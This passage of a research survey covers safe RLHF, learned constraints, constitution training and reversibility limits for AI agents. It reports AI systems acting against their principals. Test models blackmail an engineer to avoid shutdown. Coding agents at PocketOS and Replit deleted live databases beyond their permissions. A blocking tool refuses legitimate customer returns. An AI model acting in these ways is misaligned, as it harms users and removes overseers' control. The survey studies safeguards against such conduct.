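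The method also needs a model of how the world changes and a list of relevant features, both of which the researchers supplied. It can't detect preferences that people didn't have to act to satisfy. People want oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there, so the agent would not infer that they care about it.

### Separate labels for help and harm

People can also judge behaviour directly. The standard way to train language models on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But a single score mixes helpfulness with safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer, so a person who has to choose one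 response must weigh helpfulness against safety.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collect separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers first mark each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a cost model C, whose score is above zero for a harmful response and below zero for a harmless one.

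Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limit the average instead:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the response, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. This is a constrained MDP with a learned cost, solved with the Lagrangian method. Human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, was both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training.

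*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) later compared several methods by how often their responses beat those of the model before this training:

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's own method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Training for helpfulness alone also made responses less harmful, and the paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in language. Dai and colleagues stress that the two often conflict. Both can be right because the figures are averages over many prompts. The aims may agree on most prompts and conflict on the few where the constraint matters.

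A limit on the average cost can miss those few, as it did with the robot that starts a fire on one trip in 10,000. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model may exceed each cost level no more often than the reference model does. This prevents it from offsetting more frequent disasters with many mild responses, but if the reference model produces a disaster once in 10,000 responses, the new one may too.

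Other successors address different gaps. Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one that holds with high probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem of the delivery robot that alternates between two routes, proving that the final model, and not only the average over training, comes close to the best permitted one. The remaining error depends partly on how accurately the method estimates reward and cost from data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as it generates each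 response.

### Labels for whole runs

A run can be unsafe even when no single step is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) includes a task in which a simulated car may leave a safe zone briefly but must not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside it. A designer who knew this rule could add a counter to the state, as with the robot on the bomb, but Low and Kumar assume nobody has written the rule down and people can only label whole runs as safe or unsafe.

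A neural network with a memory reads each run and assigns every step a probability of being safe. The product of these probabilities is the network's estimate of the probability that the whole run is safe. If each of 100 steps gets 99.9%, the run gets about 90%, but a single step at 10% reduces that to 9%. This is how the network learns which steps make a run unsafe, although the labels don't identify them. The agent can also read the network's memory, so it can detect when it has to be careful.

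On simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way learned to keep at least 90% of their runs safe, but they earned somewhat less reward. The network classified about 97% to 99% of runs correctly, but it had learned from about 400,000 program-labelled runs per task. A person labelling one run every ten seconds would need more than 1,100 hours per task. The runs came from an agent trained without any constraint, so the method requires letting an agent behave unsafely first, at least in a simulator.

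### Errors where examples are rare

A learned constraint can apply to situations that nobody listed, whereas a written rule covers only what its author thought of. A cost model can score a new sentence, and a classifier can recognise a dangerous pattern that its designers couldn't have described. But a learned constraint needs examples, while a written rule against starting fires applies even to the first fire.

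If one kind of harm occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, and people label 10,000 responses chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that they see no example of it. A cost model that scores every such response as harmless can still be right 99.99% of the time, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that the model can detect this harm. Designers can search for rare harms deliberately. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues had researchers try to provoke harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training set. This helps with the harms that the researchers think to look for.

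Training then makes the cost model's errors matter more. The language model gains nothing from responses that the cost model overrates as harmful, but it gets full reward for helpful-looking responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, so training encourages it to produce more of them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason to estimate improvements directly from people's feedback instead of using a learned reward model. It also aims to keep the language model within its limits during training.

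The same paper also describes how errors in estimating the remaining margin matter more near the limit. Some methods keep an agent away from a limit with a force that grows roughly as one divided by that margin. If the margin is 1 and the estimate is 0.05 too low, the force is about 5% too strong. If the margin is only 0.1, the same error doubles the force. If the estimate is too high, the force is too weak just when the agent is about to break the constraint. The best permitted policy often lies exactly at the limit, as it does for the delivery robot, so training tends to move the agent towards the place where these errors do the most damage.

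### Asking before touching anything

An agent can ask people about constraints it is unsure of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent has a list of features that it may or may not be allowed to change. The agent first plans as if it could change none of them, then asks about the ones it would benefit most from being allowed to change.

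Suppose the household robot needs ten moves to deliver the box if it leaves everything alone. Rolling back a carpet would save four moves, and shifting a chair would save one. If it may ask only one question, it should ask about the carpet. The robot leaves the carpet in place until the owner agrees, so missing information only slows it down. With a learned cost model, missing information can make the robot more dangerous.

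The robot can ask only about features its model includes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. A robot with no concept of a sleeping person could not have asked whether to avoid one. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback takes a lot of effort to collect and may arrive late or be biased, and that a robot may describe the world in terms its owner doesn't understand.

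### Principles in ordinary language

Because language models are trained on a great deal of text about human life, designers can also state limits in ordinary language and train a model to apply them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its language model Claude to have, and plays a central part in Claude's training. Such a document needs no formula for harm or list of features, but the model has to interpret it, and nobody can calculate whether the model will comply.

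Written principles can make demonstrations less ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a written specification of their behaviour, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Similarly, ten trips through the dining room fit many rules, but a note reading "mind the vase" would single out one.

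In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over to new situations. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could act through tools, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the earlier safety training had used conversations without tools, and the researchers think this is largely why the models behaved badly.

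Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. Conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Claude had rewritten each answer in these conversations to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

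Training on the advice conversations improved behaviour on separate, broader audits, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

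These findings suggest that teaching models reasons generalizes better than giving them examples of correct behaviour alone. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they warn that even a score of zero on their tests would not guarantee safety in every situation. After constitutional training, models gave different answers about their beliefs depending on whether the question referred to "Claude" or "you", so they had not fully adopted the character the document describes.

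Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which came from the most successful of many training sets and a few kinds of test. So a designer can't assume that a model will follow a principle in new situations just because it did so in old ones. A model that misbehaves in 1% of such dilemmas is also much safer than one that does so in 22%, but a low rate is not a constraint, since a rule against blackmail allows no exceptions.

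## Can language-model agents be given formal limits on side effects?

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its task concerned only the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a command that deleted the storage volume, as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The token gave access to everything in the account. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion sent directly to its programming interface (API) took effect at once. The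 outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and Railway has since recovered the data.

Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported a similar accident, in which an agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

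Developers now test agents for destructive actions. On one such test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes engages in "reckless or destructive actions". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour, a category that includes more than destructive actions. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

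### What the gridworld formulas need

Researchers designed impact penalties for agents in environments that a computer can describe completely. Relative reachability needs a list of states, which is already impractical beyond small gridworlds, and a coding agent faces far more states because a single folder can hold thousands of files. Much of what a coding agent can affect is also hidden from it. A Windows junction, for example, makes one folder's contents appear inside another, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case where an agent handled these links wrongly.

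AUP needs Q-values for its auxiliary goals. A gridworld agent can learn these by trying each action many times, but nobody will let an agent repeatedly delete a live database to learn the Q-values of deleting it.

Both methods also need a harmless way to do nothing. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that doesn't answer a customer has still affected the customer. In 2026, several research groups therefore turned to the narrower question of whether the agent could undo each action.

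### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent organising a conference has read the guest list, drafted a programme, booked a hotel that charges for cancellations and paid a non-refundable deposit. The user then moves the conference to another city. In the paper's terms, reading the list was idempotent because it changed nothing, drafting the programme was reversible because the agent can delete the draft, booking the hotel was compensable because the agent can cancel for a fee, and paying the deposit was irreversible. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an action conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for a compensable action or fully satisfy the request after an irreversible one.

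The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the difficult part is putting each action in the right class. Zhai and colleagues describe an idempotent action as one that leaves the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a database meets that condition. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) avoids this confusion by recording separately whether a tool changes anything and whether repeating a call makes a difference.

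Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that cause unavoidable loss if the user changes the request. With a ratio of 0.75, that would be at least 25 actions in 100. But this holds only if the agent uses its riskier tools as often as the others, and an agent may read fifty files for every email it sends.

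*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible an agent's actions are, from 0 to 1. Before the agent changes anything, a program searches a handwritten table for steps that would reverse the change. An exact reversal scores w, the table author's confidence in that entry. If the reversal works only under a stated condition, such as a deadline, it scores w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If reversing the change loses something, such as a cancellation fee, the score is w(1 − loss). An action that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system scores 0. The program blocks any plan in which a step scores below 0.80. With a w of 0.95, a step with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while a step with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and blocks the plan.

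A plan is scored by its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible action is enough to block it. But ten cancellations that each score 0.855 get the same score as one, although the agent pays ten fees.

The most detailed scheme is by Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who define five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| Can the action be undone? | Reversibility Classes | POLAR | Zhai and colleagues |
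|---|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing | R0, no effect | not checked | idempotent |
| Yes, exactly | R1, restorable | tier 1, or tier 2 if a condition holds | reversible |
| Not exactly, but a further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | R2, compensable | tier 3 | compensable |
| Only with outside help or open-ended effort | R3, hard to recover | no separate tier | compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost |
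| No | R4, irreversible | tiers 4 and 5 | irreversible |

An action counts as R1 only if someone recorded the previous state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition because the agent could not recover the data. Railway could, so R3 fits better than R4, although the deletion looked like R4 at first.

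The schemes disagree about how to classify even an ordinary action like sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, since deleting it does not make the readers forget it. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive for the same reason. A mail program handles an email with the wrong meeting time and one with a customer's medical records in the same way, but a correction can fix only the first.

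### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable.

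The review was a weak check. An AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the 148 tools, and Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, approved them in batches. No second person rated the tools independently. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the match rate of about 51% therefore does not measure the registry's accuracy or how well people would agree. At least some of the differences came from unsettled definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure.

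MCP also lets a tool's provider label it, for example as read-only or destructive. These labels are only hints, and the standard warns against trusting them unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes for 481 tools and got a different class from the registry's for 118, about a quarter. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether a person had to approve the call. Under the hints, 20 of these would have run without the approval that the registry required, and 41 would have needed approval that the registry did not require. The registry is itself a draft, so we cannot tell from these figures which of the two is right. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that such annotations are common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

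For some tools, no fixed label is right in every case. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The effect of closing a browser tab can depend on the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

### When an undo destroys someone else's work

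Undoing an agent's action can do damage even when it restores the original state exactly. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a table in a database, and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also erased the other user's row.

The choice of baseline matters here as it did in the gridworlds. Compared with the starting state, the database has not changed, so an impact penalty would be zero. Inaction from the start gives the same result, because without the agent there would have been no table to hold the row. The deletion is a change only relative to stepwise inaction, since doing nothing at that moment would have left the row in place. The agent's undo is a case of offsetting that destroyed a bystander's work.

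Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased whatever a colleague had written since. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo therefore has to protect later work as well as restore the earlier state, and sometimes no automatic procedure can do both.

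### Permission before the action

The classes are most useful for deciding when an agent needs permission. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them. It needs approval or an agreed budget for R2 actions, and separate approval for each R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own initiative. A tool that isn't in the registry counts as R4.

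The researchers applied a version of this policy to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, this version also required approval for calls that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The policy would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The policy caught the 11 extra cases only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have paused the agent 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. The recordings can't show whether people would have read those requests carefully or just clicked "approve".

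POLAR blocks actions instead of asking about them. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service tasks in three industries. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. It rose for four of the six models on airline bookings but often fell in retail, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. The retail score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

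Searching for ways to undo changes didn't clearly help either. In a separate test on airline tasks, one version of POLAR had almost no reversals to find, so it refused nearly every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a benefit beyond cautious refusal. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and nobody determined which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful.

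Kovalenko and Redchych instead try to teach small models to ask for confirmation before making destructive tool calls. Every tool in their simulated office has a declared effect, and they call a run effect-safe if the user has confirmed every destructive call in advance, the agent never repeats a change that would have a further effect the second time, and the agent reads data before changing it. A program can check these conditions by replaying the run, much as an automaton checks a rule in temporal logic. Before training, the model made 94 deletions and sent messages without confirmation in the main test. Training taught it to ask before using familiar tools, but it asked much less often with new ones because it had linked asking to the tools' names. Including each tool's effect in its description helped only a little.

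A rule about confirmation also needs a way to detect when the user has confirmed, just as the rule about the hall needs a way to detect when the baby is awake. POLAR has an optional mode that searches the user's recent messages for words of agreement. Kang and colleagues have not validated this mode, and they single out negation in other languages as a problem.

A gate in front of an agent's tools might not have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's API, so a gate that recognised only named tools would have had nothing to check, or at most a line of code. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their classifier handles arbitrary code reliably. Limits set by the service that receives the command don't depend on a gate recognising it. Railway already offered tokens restricted to one project and one environment, and a token for the staging environment could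 not have deleted the live volume. After the accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on website deletions to API deletions, which made them reversible without any change to the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue for the same kind of remedy, since better planning cannot reduce the harm from an irreversible action once the agent has taken it.

### An impact penalty without Q-values

Classes divide actions into a few groups, whereas an impact penalty can weigh any action against its benefit. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's comparison with a baseline action but replace its Q-values with scores from several evaluators. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The penalty for action a in state s is

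Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as asking a person. The agent has its own estimate U of how useful each action is, and takes the one with the highest U − λΔ.

Suppose deleting an old folder has a usefulness of 8 and asking first has a usefulness of 3. One evaluator scores asking at 9 and deleting at 4, and another scores them at 8 and 7. The penalty for deleting is then 5 + 1 = 6. With λ at 0.5, deleting comes to 8 − 3 = 5, so the agent deletes the folder. With λ at 0.9, it comes to 2.6, so the agent asks. Like AUP, the formula penalises an action even when the evaluators score it above the baseline.

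Instead of choosing λ in advance, Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here the loss ℓₜ is 1 if the step broke a rule and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises the weight λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level over time if one step in ten is a violation. Designers use nearly the same rule to enforce a cost budget during training, but here it adjusts the weight while the agent is at work.

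The rule gives a guarantee that holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. Let λ_safe be a weight high enough to make the agent always take the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. Above λ_safe there are no violations, so the weight can only fall. It can therefore never exceed λ_safe by more than one step, η. Since the weight also records the total loss so far, this limits the total, and the average loss over the first T steps is at most

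α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

If the weight starts at 0 and λ_safe is 1, the limit is 21% after 100 steps and 11.1% after 1,000.

The rule as written also lets the weight fall below zero, which would reward the agent for actions that alarm its evaluators. A thousand steps without a violation would lower the weight by 10, and reversing that drop would take more than 110 violations in a row. Stopping the weight at zero, as Overman and Bayati do in one experiment, prevents this and keeps the guarantee.

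They tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored its options for qualities such as honesty and fairness. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps. A violation counts only if a better option was available.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
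|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

With a target of 10%, the agent broke the rules about half as often as without a penalty. The reward fell from 54 to 49, but each figure has an uncertainty of around 8 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The violation rates were much lower than the theorem guarantees for such short runs. If λ_safe were 1, the guaranteed limit for 100 steps would be about the same as the agent's violation rate without a penalty.

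The game has no do-nothing action, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline. To find it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the violations in every option before each move. This made the problem easier, because a designer with those counts could simply forbid the options that break a rule. The experiment therefore supports the method for adjusting the weight, but it doesn't establish that the evaluators can find harm that nobody has already identified.

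Outside a game, the assumptions are harder to meet. The baseline action must never cause a loss, which is doubtful for an agent that is halfway through moving a database. The evaluators must also score every other action differently from the baseline. If they score a command to delete a volume the same as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no weight on the penalty can prevent it. Finally, someone has to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati prove that reports arriving up to D steps late add at most D/T to the bound after T steps, which is five percentage points for a 50-step delay over 1,000 steps. But some losses, such as a leaked password, may never be discovered.

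Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that their method controls the long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions as well. An agent that deletes one live database in 10,000 steps has a violation rate of 0.01%, far below a target of 10%. The weight would rise by 0.09 after the deletion, and nine steps without a violation would reverse the increase.
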